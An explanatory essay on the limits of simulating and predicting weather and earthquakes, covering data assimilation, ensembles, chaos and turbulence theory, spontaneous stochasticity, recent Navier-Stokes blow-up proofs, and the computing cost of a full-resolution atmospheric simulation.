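# Limits to simulating and predicting weather, earthquakes and other disasters

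## What it would take to foresee disasters by simulation

Weather services forecast storms by simulation. They measure the current state of the atmosphere, enter it into a computer program that applies the laws of motion and heat, and run the program faster than real time. This method, numerical weather prediction, gives useful forecasts of the general weather pattern for eight to ten days ahead. Seismologists have no comparable method for earthquakes and instead estimate probabilities over years or decades.

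People have disagreed since the 1950s about how much more simulation could predict. One view is that no amount of computation will make it possible to forecast a single earthquake or a storm far in the future in detail, because small errors grow, no network of instruments can measure the present finely enough, and a full simulation would be too large. The other view is that a superintelligence (an intelligence far above the human level in all fields, though still bound by the laws of physics) could overcome many of these obstacles with better models and sensors, with shortcuts that skip the detail, or by controlling storms it could not predict.

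### A storm three weeks away

The manager of a harbour on the west coast of Ireland might want to know today whether a severe storm will strike the harbour in three weeks. Atlantic winter storms usually form, deepen and decay within about a week, so this storm does not exist yet, and the simulation has to produce it from conditions that have no visible connection with Ireland. High-level winds can carry a disturbance around the globe in that time, so the forecaster needs to know the state of the whole atmosphere.

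Forecasting the weather also requires simulating the water, ice and land beneath the air. The *Integrated Forecasting System*, the global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), couples the atmosphere to models of the ocean, waves, sea ice, land and lakes. High waves drag on the wind and can limit how far a low-pressure system deepens. A big storm can draw up cold water, which then affects the storm. Soil moisture and snow change how much heat and water the air takes up.

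According to the May 2026 edition of ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide*, the centre currently issues detailed forecasts up to day 15. For days 16 to 42, it gives probabilities that a seven-day period will differ from what is normal for the place and season. The manager might learn that the week in question is somewhat more likely than usual to be windy, but not the date or track of a storm. The dispute is over whether this lack of detail comes from today's methods or from the atmosphere itself.

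### How forecasters compute the weather

According to ECMWF's *From space to forecast*, the centre receives about 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million available to its model after quality control. Most of those 60 million come from around 90 satellite instruments. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys supply detail that satellites miss, and forecasters use their measurements to detect biases in the satellite readings.

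The simulation divides the atmosphere into boxes. ECMWF's main model has grid points about 9 km apart and 137 vertical levels, which makes about 860 million boxes. It does not directly represent anything smaller than a box. Its initial conditions, the estimated state from which the forecast starts, contain on the order of a billion unknowns, according to ECMWF's 2025 history of its methods. More than 20 million observations enter each 12-hour cycle, according to *GraphDOP* (2024), a paper on forecasting directly from observations, so there are roughly fifty unknowns for every observation.

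Forecasters close the gap by data assimilation. They start from the previous forecast for the present hour, which carries forward the information in earlier observations, and correct it with the new ones. For a single temperature the arithmetic is short. Suppose the previous forecast gives 10 °C with a typical error of 2 °C, and a thermometer reads 13 °C with a typical error of 1 °C. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate x is the one that minimises the penalty

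J(x) = (x − 10)²/2² + (x − 13)²/1²

The combined estimate is 12.4 °C, closer to the thermometer reading because the thermometer is more reliable. The estimate's typical error is about 0.9 °C, smaller than that of either source.

Most global centres apply the same idea to the whole atmosphere at once. *4D-Var for numerical weather prediction* (Bonavita and Lean, 2021) describes their method as a search for the model trajectory most consistent with both the previous forecast and all observations in a window of 6 to 12 hours. The fourth dimension in "4D" is time. The program adjusts the state at the start of the window, runs the model forward, compares each observation with the simulated air at the same place and time, and adjusts the starting state again. A wind reading at noon can therefore correct the estimate for a place upstream at six in the morning.

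According to ECMWF, only algorithms that assume bell-shaped errors and nearly proportional responses are practical for a problem with a billion unknowns. Those assumptions may not hold in the air around a developing storm. A better method could presumably extract more from the same observations, though how much more is an open question.

A reanalysis reconstructs the weather of past decades by using data assimilation to combine observations with a weather model. The main one is ECMWF's ERA5. It is an estimate, and where observations were sparse it comes largely from the model. Researchers still often treat it as the record of what happened, and most AI weather models (neural networks that predict the next state of the atmosphere without solving the equations of motion) are trained on it.

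The program starts from the initial conditions and calculates the state of the atmosphere a few minutes later. For each box, it works out how pressure differences, the Earth's rotation and heating accelerate the air, and it moves heat and moisture along with the wind. It then repeats the calculation from the new state. ECMWF's program does part of this arithmetic on waves that span the globe instead of on boxes, which saves time without changing the logic. ECMWF notes in a companion history of its model that the routine forecasts still use the approximation that the weight of the air balances the vertical difference in pressure. This is accurate for a low-pressure system a thousand kilometres across but inaccurate inside a thunderstorm.

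Thunderclouds, gusts and raindrops are too small for a 9 km grid to resolve, but together they move much of the atmosphere's heat and water. Modellers represent their average effect with formulas called parameterisations, which use the temperature, humidity and wind in a grid box to calculate its rain, heating or friction. A finer grid does not always let modellers drop a formula, because it may resolve a process only partly, and then neither the formula nor the model's basic equations alone work well. ECMWF's course slides *Parametrization of atmospheric physical processes* (2025) mark these "grey zones" for deep and shallow convection, the rising of warm air in tall and low clouds.

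The quality of these formulas matters a good deal for the harbour manager. Between 2006 and 2008 ECMWF improved its formula for convection, and it counts the resulting gain in skill as a breakthrough. Among other things, the model became much better at the Madden-Julian oscillation, a belt of tropical rain that drifts eastward over several weeks and shifts the odds of storms far away. But ECMWF concedes that simple statistical models still reproduce heat fluxes measured over land better than the physical models do, especially in extremes. The formulas can evidently still be improved without simulating every gust.

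Finally, forecasters run an ensemble, many forecasts from slightly different starts. ECMWF runs 50 members to day 15, plus one unperturbed control. For the sub-seasonal range, it runs 100 and a control on a coarser grid of about 36 km. To choose the starts, it repeats the data assimilation with small random changes to the observations, the model and surface conditions such as sea temperature, each change about as large as the likely error. If 15 of 50 members show a gale at the harbour, the chance is roughly 30 per cent, provided the ensemble represents the real uncertainty fairly. Centres were slow to adopt ensembles and kept to a single best guess for about two decades because many forecasts required too much computing, as Van Nostrand and Altair recount in an essay on the uses of chaos theory. ECMWF and its American counterpart began operational ensembles in 1992.

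To judge all this, forecasters need a score. A direct comparison of maps flatters everyone, since any forecast with a cold January and a warm July will correlate with the facts. ECMWF (2015) therefore subtracts the climate average first and compares only the anomalies, the departures from normal. If f is the forecast anomaly at a grid point and o the real one, the anomaly correlation over all points is, in its simplest form,

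Σ f·o / √(Σ f² · Σ o²)

The anomaly correlation equals 1 when the forecast and observed patterns match perfectly, 0 when they don't match at all and −1 when they are mirror images. By convention, the forecast positions of highs and lows have no practical value when it is below 0.6. ECMWF reports that its control forecast typically falls to 0.6 around day 8 or 9, and its ensemble average around day 10.

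The ensemble average scores best because averaging smooths away whatever the members disagree about. But it may be useless as a picture of a storm. If fifty members each put the storm in a different place, their average is a broad, faint low that nobody will observe. So "skill to day 10" does not mean that anyone can predict a gale at a particular harbour ten days ahead.

### Predicting, giving odds and controlling

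The manager's question combines tasks with different requirements. Predicting the event means stating that a storm will strike a particular harbour on a particular day. Giving its probability means stating, for instance, that the chance is 12 per cent when the seasonal normal is 8 per cent. That statement can be sound even if no storm comes, so we check such forecasts over many cases. Storms should follow about 12 per cent of the forecasts that gave a 12 per cent chance. A forecaster who repeated the seasonal normal every day would pass this check but help nobody, so good probabilities must also depart from the normal when the state of the atmosphere warrants it.

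Controlling a storm means acting on the air so that the storm weakens or misses. This still requires prediction, because anyone who pushes the air has to know roughly what will happen with the push and what would have happened without it. But someone who can push repeatedly, and measure again after each push, needs a good forecast only from one push to the next, not for three weeks, so a limit on how far ahead a storm can be predicted doesn't necessarily prevent steering it.

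### Laplace's intelligence and von Neumann's programme

The hope of complete prediction is usually traced to *Essay on probabilities* (1814), by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body, and could analyse all these data. "Nothing would be uncertain" to it, past or future. His evidence came from astronomy, above all the return of Halley's comet in 1759, which astronomers had calculated in advance. In his view, a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, and the two look different only because of human ignorance.

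Sceptics could cite the same pages, where Laplace held that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from such an intelligence and treated probability as the proper tool for minds that know only part of the facts. The thought experiment also assumes complete data and unlimited calculation, which forecasters lack.

Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann tried to put part of the idea into practice. He was building an early computer at Princeton and had made meteorology one of its main uses. The physicist Freeman Dyson heard him lecture on the project and later summarized its aim: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." The wording is Dyson's, not a quotation from the lecture (Today in Science History, *Unstable Quotes*). In Dyson's recollection, aircraft with smoke generators would warm or cool the air at the most sensitive spots,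 and computers able to find those spots were ten years away.

Dyson thought the plan failed because von Neumann did not know about chaos, in which small differences between two states grow until the states are no more alike than two random ones. A small push to chaotic air will usually shift it into another motion that is just as unpredictable. This is a strong objection to relying on a single well-aimed push, but a weaker one to making repeated corrections.

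Von Neumann's published programme was also more cautious than the remembered version. In the 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, he expected intervention in weather and climate within "a few decades". The main method he discussed was changing the share of sunlight that the Earth retains, perhaps by spreading thin layers of coloured matter over ice, at a cost comparable to that of building the railways. He thought hurricanes might be "corrected or at least depressed". But he wrote that the main difficulty was predicting in detail what such interventions would do. Control in the essay therefore depends on prediction, whereas Dyson's aphorism applies control to what cannot be predicted.

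Computer forecasting met early opposition, partly from inside the field. According to *Chaos in the Atmosphere* (2024), a history from the American Institute of Physics, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that "the self-amplification of small details" would ruin computed forecasts. Philip Thompson, who had worked with the first computer forecasters, estimated in 1956 that accurate prediction would never extend beyond about two weeks, a week short of the harbour manager's storm.

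### Where the difficulty could lie

One possible bottleneck is measuring the present state. Measurements have gaps and errors, and forecasts have barely used data on some very important factors. Clouds, for example, are a key source of uncertainty, but ECMWF announced the first use of satellite cloud-radar data in its global system only in June 2026. If measurement is the obstacle, more and better sensors should keep extending how far ahead we can forecast.

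Another is computing the future from that state, which covers the coarse grid, the formulas and the amount of arithmetic. Errors in this step are easily mistaken for the effects of poor measurement. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published the first numerical forecast, calculated by hand, in 1922. The result was nothing like real weather, and Richardson blamed the wind data. The meteorologist Carl-Gustav Rossby objected in 1956, as AIP recounts, that people routinely made decent one-day forecasts from very primitive data, so the failure must have had a more fundamental cause. Later work traced it largely to a mismatch between the wind and pressure values, which set off spurious waves in the calculation. Modern centres remove such mismatches during data assimilation. Finer instruments or a larger computer would not have fixed the problem without this better method.

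The remaining possible limit is noise that no instrument can remove. Air molecules move at random, and quantum physics rules out knowing their exact positions and speeds at once, as Laplace's intelligence would have to. These disturbances are tiny compared with a storm, so they matter only if the atmosphere amplifies them to the size of a storm within the forecast period. If it does, even the best sensors and computers would not help.

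The problem of measurement is most severe for earthquakes. A quake begins when the stress on a fault, a fracture between two blocks of rock, overcomes the friction that locks it. Most damaging quakes start between a few kilometres and a few tens of kilometres down, and the deepest borehole reaches only about 12 km. Satellites can observe the atmosphere but not the rock at these depths, so seismologists record the shaking and slow bending of the surface and infer the stress and friction below. Their models are also slow to test. A weather forecaster finds out within days whether a forecast was right, but a given stretch of fault may break once a century or less often, so errors in a model can go undetected for decades. Seismologists therefore distinguish predictions from forecasts. An earthquake prediction states that a quake of a given size will strike a given place within a given short time,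 and no method of making one has proved reliable. An earthquake forecast gives the probability of quakes in a region over a given period, and several countries routinely publish such forecasts.

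## Theory: how small errors in the air become large ones

The effect of a small error in a forecast's initial conditions depends on how fast the atmosphere amplifies it. In the 1960s, Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave two accounts of how such errors grow. In the first, better data always make it possible to forecast further ahead, while in the second, improving the data eventually stops extending the forecast.

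### Exponential growth

In 1963 Lorenz published a model of three equations, a drastic simplification of air that overturns because it is warmer below than above:

dX/dt = 10(Y − X)

dY/dt = X(28 − Z) − Y

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

X stands for the speed of the overturning, and Y and Z for differences in temperature. Nothing in the equations is random. Yet the model is chaotic, so two runs from almost identical starts drift apart. While the gap between the runs is small, it grows on average like a debt at compound interest:

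δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

Here δ₀ is the starting error, δ(t) is the error after a time t, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average growth rate of a very small error. If Δ is the largest error a forecaster can tolerate, the forecast stays useful for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a weather example, we need a value of λ. Lorenz suggested in a 1972 talk that errors in the position and strength of low-pressure systems double about every three days, according to Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. That makes λ about 0.23 per day. Suppose a wind forecast becomes useless once it is wrong by 8 metres per second. A starting error of 1 metre per second then allows 9 days. An error of 0.1 allows 19 days, 0.01 allows 29 and 0.001 allows 39. Every tenfold cut buys the same ten days, because ln(10)/0.23 is 10.

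This progress is slow, but it has no limit. To answer the harbour manager who asks about a storm in three weeks, forecasters would need a starting error of about 0.06 metres per second, sixteen times smaller than the first one above. If errors grew only exponentially, reaching that accuracy would be an engineering problem.

The growth rate is also only an average. Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, uses the 1963 model to show how much it varies. He follows a small ring of starting points. From some parts of the model's range, the ring keeps its shape for a while, but from others it soon stretches so far that the forecaster can't tell which of two regimes the system will enter. Real weather behaves similarly, so some situations can be predicted further ahead than the average horizon of two weeks. An ensemble can identify these situations because its members stay close together in them.

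The formula for T holds only if both the starting error and the tolerated error are very small, as *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) points out. Popular accounts usually leave out this condition. In the 1963 model, "small" means small compared with the full range of the model's motion. The atmosphere contains motions of every size from a millimetre to thousands of kilometres, so an error that is small for a cyclone can be very large for a gust.

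### Why many scales change the answer

In the title of a 1972 talk, Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Palmer traces the talk's content to a technical paper from 1969, although people usually connect the butterfly with the 1963 model. A low-pressure system contains clouds, and each cloud contains smaller eddies. Errors in the clouds double faster than errors in the low, and errors in the eddies double faster still. The 1963 equations can't represent this because they don't describe how motions of different sizes affect each other.

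In the 1969 paper, Lorenz proposed that certain fluids with many scales of motion are formally deterministic but look random to any observer. In these fluids, two states that differ by a small observational error become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". This contradicts the formula for T. In 2014, Palmer and two co-authors named this behavior the "real butterfly effect" to distinguish it from ordinary exponential growth.

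Palmer explains the idea with a thought experiment. Suppose that observations are perfect and that a weather model's only fault is to treat the air inside each grid box as uniform. The model forecasts low-pressure systems well for seven days. Halving the grid spacing confines the errors to smaller motions, where they grow faster. If each halving doubles the speed at which errors grow, the first halving adds three and a half days to the forecast and the second adds one and three-quarters. After infinitely many halvings, the total is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or 14 days.

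The factor of one half is an assumption, chosen for easy arithmetic. A theory that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1941 supplies a value for turbulent air. Wind shear or heating feeds energy into large swirls. These break up into smaller ones, and so on down, until viscosity, the internal friction of the air, turns the motion into heat. Let ε be the energy that passes down this cascade per second in each kilogram of air. A swirl of size ℓ and speed u carries an energy of about u² per kilogram, and it hands that energy on in about one eddy turnover time, τ = ℓ/u. It follows that

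ε ≈ u² / (ℓ/u) = u³/ℓ

u ≈ (εℓ)^(1/3)

τ = ℓ/u ≈ ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3)

The turnover time is therefore proportional to size to the power 2/3. A swirl half as large takes 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, times as long to turn over.

Valadão and colleagues credit the meteorologist Douglas Lilly with the next step. If the forecast has the small swirls wrong, they push the next larger swirl the wrong way. By the time that swirl has turned over once, the error in its speed is about as large as the speed itself, and it passes the error on to a swirl twice its size. The time an error needs to reach the largest swirls is therefore the sum of the turnover times on the way up. If τ₀ is the turnover time of the largest swirls, an error that starts at infinitely small scales arrives after

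T ≈ τ₀ (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = τ₀ / (1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7 τ₀

The sum is finite, although it has infinitely many terms, because an error crosses the smallest scales almost instantly. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues, 2024) uses typical values for the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest kilometre or so of air. There, ε is 0.04 square metres per second cubed and the largest swirls are 1 km across. These swirls move at 3.4 metres per second and turn over in just under five minutes. With these values, the sum gives the following times.

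| Size of the swirls in which the error starts | Time until the 1 km swirls are unpredictable |
|---|---|
| 1 km | 4.9 minutes |
| 500 m | 7.9 minutes |
| 125 m | 11.1 minutes |
| 1 m | 13.1 minutes |
| 1 mm | 13.2 minutes |

Taking measurements every metre instead of every 500 metres would extend the forecast by about five minutes, and taking them every millimetre would add about a further five seconds.

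### How small the first error would have to be

Viscosity might allow more precise measurements to keep extending the forecast. It smooths away all swirls smaller than the Kolmogorov length, so the swirls in real air have a minimum size. An error confined to still smaller distances grows exponentially, as in the 1963 model, so each tenfold cut in the error extends the forecast by the same amount of time. This would help forecasters only if their instruments were precise enough to confine errors to those distances.

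The answer depends on the Reynolds number, which compares the momentum of a flow with its viscosity:

Re = U₀L₀/ν

U₀ and L₀ are the speed and size of the largest swirls, and ν is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. Syrup creeping off a spoon has a Reynolds number below one. For ordinary wind of 10 metres per second and swirls of a kilometre or more, Valadão and colleagues put the Reynolds number at about a billion or higher. The Kolmogorov length is L₀ divided by Re^(3/4), which is about half a millimetre for the boundary-layer values above, so a full simulation would need a very large number of grid cells.

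The fastest swirls in the flow set the Lyapunov exponent, so it is roughly Re^(1/2)/T₀, where T₀ = L₀/U₀ is the turnover time of the largest swirls. Valadão and colleagues insert this into the formula for T and require the error to stay below the speed of the smallest swirls for the whole forecast. For a forecast of length T_p, the starting error in wind speed must then satisfy

δ₀ < U₀ Re^(−1/4) exp(−(T_p/T₀) Re^(1/2))

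With a wind of 10 metres per second, swirls of 1 km and a Reynolds number of a billion, T₀ is 100 seconds. A forecast for just those 100 seconds would stay within the exponential regime only if its starting error were below about 10^(−13,735) metres per second. The random motion of molecules makes the speed of a half-millimetre parcel of air fluctuate by a few millionths of a metre per second. No instrument could come close to the required precision, and below the level of the molecular fluctuations there is no smooth wind to measure.

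For errors of realistic size, Valadão and colleagues replace the single growth rate with one that depends on the size of the error, the finite-size Lyapunov exponent. To calculate it, they run pairs of simulations and record how long an error of size δ takes, on average, to grow by a fixed factor. For errors larger than the speed of the smallest swirls, the rate is about ε/δ², so large errors grow slowly and small ones fast. Adding up the time spent at each size gives

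T ≈ (Δ² − δ₀²)/ε

in place of the logarithm. A starting error half as large as the tolerated one gives 75 per cent of the longest possible forecast. A starting error of a tenth gives 99 per cent, and one of a hundredth gives 99.99 per cent. Better data pay off handsomely at first and then hardly at all.

### Thermal noise

A further question is whether the molecular fluctuations affect anything larger than a millimetre. The French-Belgian physicist David Ruelle argued in 1979 that turbulence would amplify them. Bandak and colleagues calculated how large a scale the effect reaches and how quickly.

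Bandak and colleagues couldn't simulate the flow directly, because the best simulations of a turbulent fluid with thermal noise reach Reynolds numbers of around 500, and the boundary layer has a Reynolds number of about 230 million. They instead used the Sabra shell model, a standard simplification of turbulence. It represents the flow by a single complex number for each size of swirl, with each size half the one before. Each number influences only its near neighbours in the sequence, under rules that imitate how real swirls exchange energy. The model doesn't represent location, so it can't contain a gust at a particular spot, but it can cover the full range of scales on an ordinary computer.

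The researchers added random kicks to this model, as strong as those that molecules deliver at 300 kelvin. In the units of the largest swirls, the noise term is about 10^(−39), which is why textbooks drop it. They then ran the model many times from exactly the same start, with different random kicks in each run. At first the runs differed only by the direct effect of the kicks. Then the differences grew exponentially, as Ruelle had expected. Randomness then spread to larger and larger scales, making each unpredictable in turn. When the researchers switched the noise off, every run came out the same.

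They define the randomisation time of a given scale as the moment when the variance between runs equals the average energy at that scale. Above about 10 cm it follows the rule

t = 3.4 ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3)

The exponents are the same as in the formula for the turnover time, and the factor of 3.4 is not far from the 2.7 given by the simple sum. For ℓ = 0.1 metres and ε = 0.04, ε^(−1/3) is 2.92 and ℓ^(2/3) is 0.215, so t is about 2 seconds. For ℓ = 1,000 metres, ℓ^(2/3) is 100 and t is about 990 seconds, or 17 minutes. The formula does not include the strength of the noise, because once the noise has grown to the speed of the smallest swirls, the remaining time depends only on the swirls. Valadão and colleagues estimate that thermal noise reaches that speed in a fraction of a second.

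Valadão and colleagues also tested the closest equivalent to a butterfly's flap in a shell model, a tiny disturbance confined to scales below the Kolmogorov length. On average over a thousand runs, viscosity first shrank the disturbance by several orders of magnitude. Without thermal noise, it later grew exponentially, so in principle the flap does matter. With thermal noise, it stopped shrinking at the level of the noise, and from then on its effect was indistinguishable from that of the random motion of molecules.

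Today's forecasts go wrong because of measurement errors and coarse grids, which introduce far larger errors than thermal noise does and would start the same process at larger scales. The calculation matters for the intrinsic limit, which is how far ahead a forecast could reach with a near-perfect model and near-perfect data. If the calculation carries over to real air, perfect instruments and an unlimited computer would not be enough to predict which way a kilometre-wide swirl will be turning in half an hour.

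### Spontaneous stochasticity

In ordinary chaos, with viscosity held fixed, runs from the same start converge on a single outcome as the noise goes to zero. But when Bandak and colleagues reduced viscosity and noise together, the spread between runs settled at a fixed width. Physicists call this spontaneous stochasticity, randomness at large scales that persists in the limit where both viscosity and noise vanish.

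An older problem shows how a deterministic law can allow this. In 1926 Richardson, who had made the first numerical forecast, studied how pairs of balloons drift apart in turbulent air. By Kolmogorov's argument, two specks of dust a distance r apart separate at a speed of about (εr)^(1/3), so

dr/dt = (εr)^(1/3)

If the specks start at the same point, r = 0, one solution is that they stay together for ever. But r = (⅔ ε^(1/3) t)^(3/2) is another solution that starts from zero, and with the boundary-layer value of ε, it puts the specks about 50 metres apart after a minute. The equation does not determine which of the two happens. Viscosity restores a single solution by making the flow smooth at very short distances, so specks at exactly the same point stay together. But the slightest noise separates them, and if viscosity is weak enough, the later distance between them hardly depends on how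 slight the noise was.

The counterpart of this equation for the wind as a whole is the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. Mathematicians had shown that these have infinitely many solutions for many rough starting states. Bandak and colleagues interpret their result to mean that noise determines which of these solutions occurs. They estimate that the noise must be stronger than about exp(−√Re) to do this. For the boundary layer, that threshold is roughly 10^(−6,560), far below the level of thermal noise.

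More encouragingly, the odds were the same whichever type of noise they used, and for Reynolds numbers from 6 million to 100 million, so the probabilities were predictable even though individual outcomes were not. That favours ensembles over single forecasts. It also matters for parameterisations, the formulas that represent motions smaller than the grid. Palmer argues that no fixed formula can represent these motions correctly, because the same large-scale state can lead to different small-scale effects. Forecasters first added a random term to such a formula in 1999, and most weather models now have one. Bandak and colleagues think these random terms would still be needed with a global grid of 1 km.

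These results come from a shell model, and Bandak and colleagues say they still need to be checked in less simplified models. Several groups have since used models closer to a real fluid. In *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice* (2025), Ortiz, Campolina and Mailybaev kept the exact form of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations, the standard equations for a viscous fluid. To save computation, they kept only a sparse set of wavelengths, which grows sparser toward small scales. The large scales again stayed random as viscosity and noise were reduced toward zero, whether the flow started rough or started smooth and then became rough.

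*Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* (Mailybaev and Moriconi, 2026) discusses a toy system simple enough for proofs. Each scale follows a chaotic rule and takes input from the next smaller one. With infinitely many scales, a single starting state has uncountably many futures. If one cuts off the smallest scales, adds noise there and then moves the cut towards zero, the outcomes approach a single probability distribution, which is the same for almost any kind of noise. Mailybaev and Moriconi call the idea a research programme for real fluids, not a settled result.

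Experiments support the effect indirectly, but no laboratory has yet observed it directly in a flow, according to *Beyond chaos* (Eyink and Goldenfeld, 2025). A mechanical test may be easier. In *Designing turbulence through hierarchies*, Tuteri and Freitas (2026) simulated a chain of pendulums in which each rod is half as long as the one above it. Thermal noise at the tip reached the top of the chain within a fraction of one large swing. Unlike a shell model, the chain is a physical system that someone could build, from rods or as an electrical circuit.

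### What mathematicians have proved

Palmer wrote in 2024 that no one knew whether the finite horizon is a rigorous property of the Navier-Stokes equations. He linked the question to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. That problem, which AI systems have since solved, asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time.

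On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that blow-up can happen, described in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, and a second system then translated it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In the solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest, which forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up while its total energy stays finite. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the approach owes much to the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singular flows out of infinitely many smooth layers. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) followed in November.

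Because of the outside force, it remained unclear whether a fluid could do this on its own. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof that it can. Working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, they proved blow-up for the Navier-Stokes equations with no outside force, starting from a smooth flow confined to a limited region, and supplied a Lean verification, according to *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026). Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster, with Matei Coiculescu, also proved the corresponding result for the Euler equations, in both human-readable and Lean-checkable forms.

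These theorems bear on predictability indirectly. As long as a flow stays smooth, the equations allow only one future from each start. After a blow-up, they no longer guarantee a single future, and Ortiz and colleagues describe this as a possible route from a smooth start to spontaneous stochasticity. The Euler equations are now known to permit blow-up, but the proofs concern specially constructed flows. They don't establish that ordinary turbulence blows up, or that small errors in it reach the large scales in a fixed time.

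The case for a limit in real air also doesn't depend on blow-up, in which speeds become infinite. A fluid consists of molecules, so the equations stop applying long before that happens, according to Quanta Magazine. Bandak and colleagues likewise cut their equations off above the molecular scale. With that cutoff, each starting state and sequence of random kicks has exactly one outcome. Forecasters need to know how fast errors grow in air with its actual viscosity and noise, and a theorem about infinite speeds does not give that rate.

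### From a kilometre of air to a storm

The boundary-layer calculation stops at swirls of 1 km, while an Atlantic storm is a thousand times wider. For ℓ = 1,000 km, the formula of Bandak and colleagues gives only about 28 hours, although forecasts of highs and lows remain useful for eight to ten days. Part of the error comes from using the value of ε near the ground, which is far larger than in most of the atmosphere. Friction consumes the energy of the winds at very roughly 2 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Spread over the whole depth of the air, this makes ε about 0.0002, and the formula then gives around a week. This is the right order of magnitude, but still shorter than the range of existing forecasts.

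The more serious objection concerns the energy spectrum, which is how energy is distributed over motions of different sizes. In Kolmogorov's theory, the energy in waves of wavenumber k (the number of waves per unit of distance) is proportional to k^(−5/3). Measurements from airliners show about this slope for wavelengths below roughly 500 km. From there up to a few thousand kilometres, the range that includes storms, the spectrum is steeper, close to k^(−3). With a steeper spectrum, small motions are much weaker relative to large ones and take longer to disturb them.

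The sum over turnover times shows how much this matters. Mailybaev and Moriconi write it for any flow in which the speed of a swirl is proportional to ℓ^h:

T ≈ τ₀ / (1 − 2^(h−1))

Kolmogorov's value of h is 1/3, which gives a sum of 2.7 turnover times. The sum rises to 4.8 if h is 2/3, and to about 15 if h is 0.9. A k^(−3) spectrum corresponds to h = 1. Swirls of all sizes then turn over in the same time, so each halving of the error's scale extends the forecast by the same amount and the sum has no limit. In the 1963 model, too, each improvement adds a fixed amount of time. Lorenz's 1969 calculation used equations for two-dimensional flow and assumed a shallower spectrum, so its finite horizon depended on that assumption.

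In the atmosphere, though, the steep range is short, with only two or three halvings of scale between 3,000 km and 500 km. Each halving adds a full turnover time of the large scales to the forecast horizon, much more than Kolmogorov's rule would give. Below 500 km the shallower spectrum takes over and the sum converges again. By this estimate, the steep spectrum extends the horizon but does not remove it. This conclusion depends on the assumption that errors below 500 km spread to larger scales as they do in Kolmogorov's turbulence.

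The Earth's rotation and the layering of the air slow the spread of small errors to larger scales. Warm air usually lies above colder, denser air (allowing for the effect of pressure), and this layering resists vertical motion. Outside storm clouds, a parcel of air pushed upwards tends to sink back, and much of the disturbance travels away as a wave instead of feeding a larger swirl. Over hundreds of kilometres, rotation keeps the wind close to a balance with the pressure field. A small error has to alter that balanced flow before it can shift a storm, and much of its energy may disperse first. Thunderstorms have the opposite effect, because they release heat within hours and can quickly spread an error from a few kilometres to a few hundred.

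Shell models and sums of turnover times include none of these processes. To calculate how an error passes from a gust to a thunderstorm to a cyclone, a modeller would need a single simulation with a grid fine enough to resolve the gust and wide enough to contain the cyclone.

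## The cost of simulating air and ground in full detail

The most thorough simulation of the atmosphere would resolve every swirl in the air, from storms a thousand kilometres wide down to the Kolmogorov length, the scale at which viscosity stops the motion, so it would need no parameterisation of turbulence. The computing power it would require can be estimated with simple arithmetic.

### Ten days of weather at half a millimetre

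Bandak and colleagues use a viscosity ν of 1.5 × 10^(−5) square metres per second for air near the ground, and a dissipation rate ε of 0.04. The Kolmogorov length is then

η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4) ≈ 0.54 mm

Suppose the model fills the lowest 10 km of the atmosphere, which holds about three-quarters of the air, with cubic cells of this size. The Earth's surface covers 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, so the volume is 5.1 × 10^18 cubic metres. Each cell has a volume of 1.6 × 10^(−10) cubic metres, so the model needs about 3 × 10^28 cells. Researchers who simulate turbulence in small boxes often use a spacing of twice the Kolmogorov length. That would reduce the computation by a factor of 16, which makes little difference with numbers this large.

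The time step depends on the fastest motion in the model. If anything travels much further than one cell in one step, the calculation usually becomes unstable. If the modellers remove sound waves from the equations and the fastest winds blow at 50 metres per second, the wind crosses a cell in 11 microseconds, so simulating ten days takes 8 × 10^10 steps. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, and keeping it would multiply the number of steps by about seven.

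Allow 1,000 arithmetic operations to update the wind, pressure, temperature and moisture in one cell for one step. The total is

3.2 × 10^28 cells × 8 × 10^10 steps × 10^3 ≈ 2.6 × 10^42 operations

An exascale computer, which does 10^18 operations a second, would take 8 × 10^16 years to run the simulation, about six million times the age of the universe. A forecast has to be ready in perhaps a day, and meeting that deadline would take 3 × 10^19 such computers working together with no loss of efficiency.

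Storing ten eight-byte numbers per cell would take 2.6 × 10^30 bytes of memory. If a single silicon atom could store each bit, this memory would weigh about 1,000 tonnes.

Even this simulation would need some parameterisations, including a formula for how cloud droplets collide and grow into rain. A droplet is about a fiftieth of a millimetre across, much smaller than a grid cell, and a typical cloud has roughly one droplet for every sixty cells.

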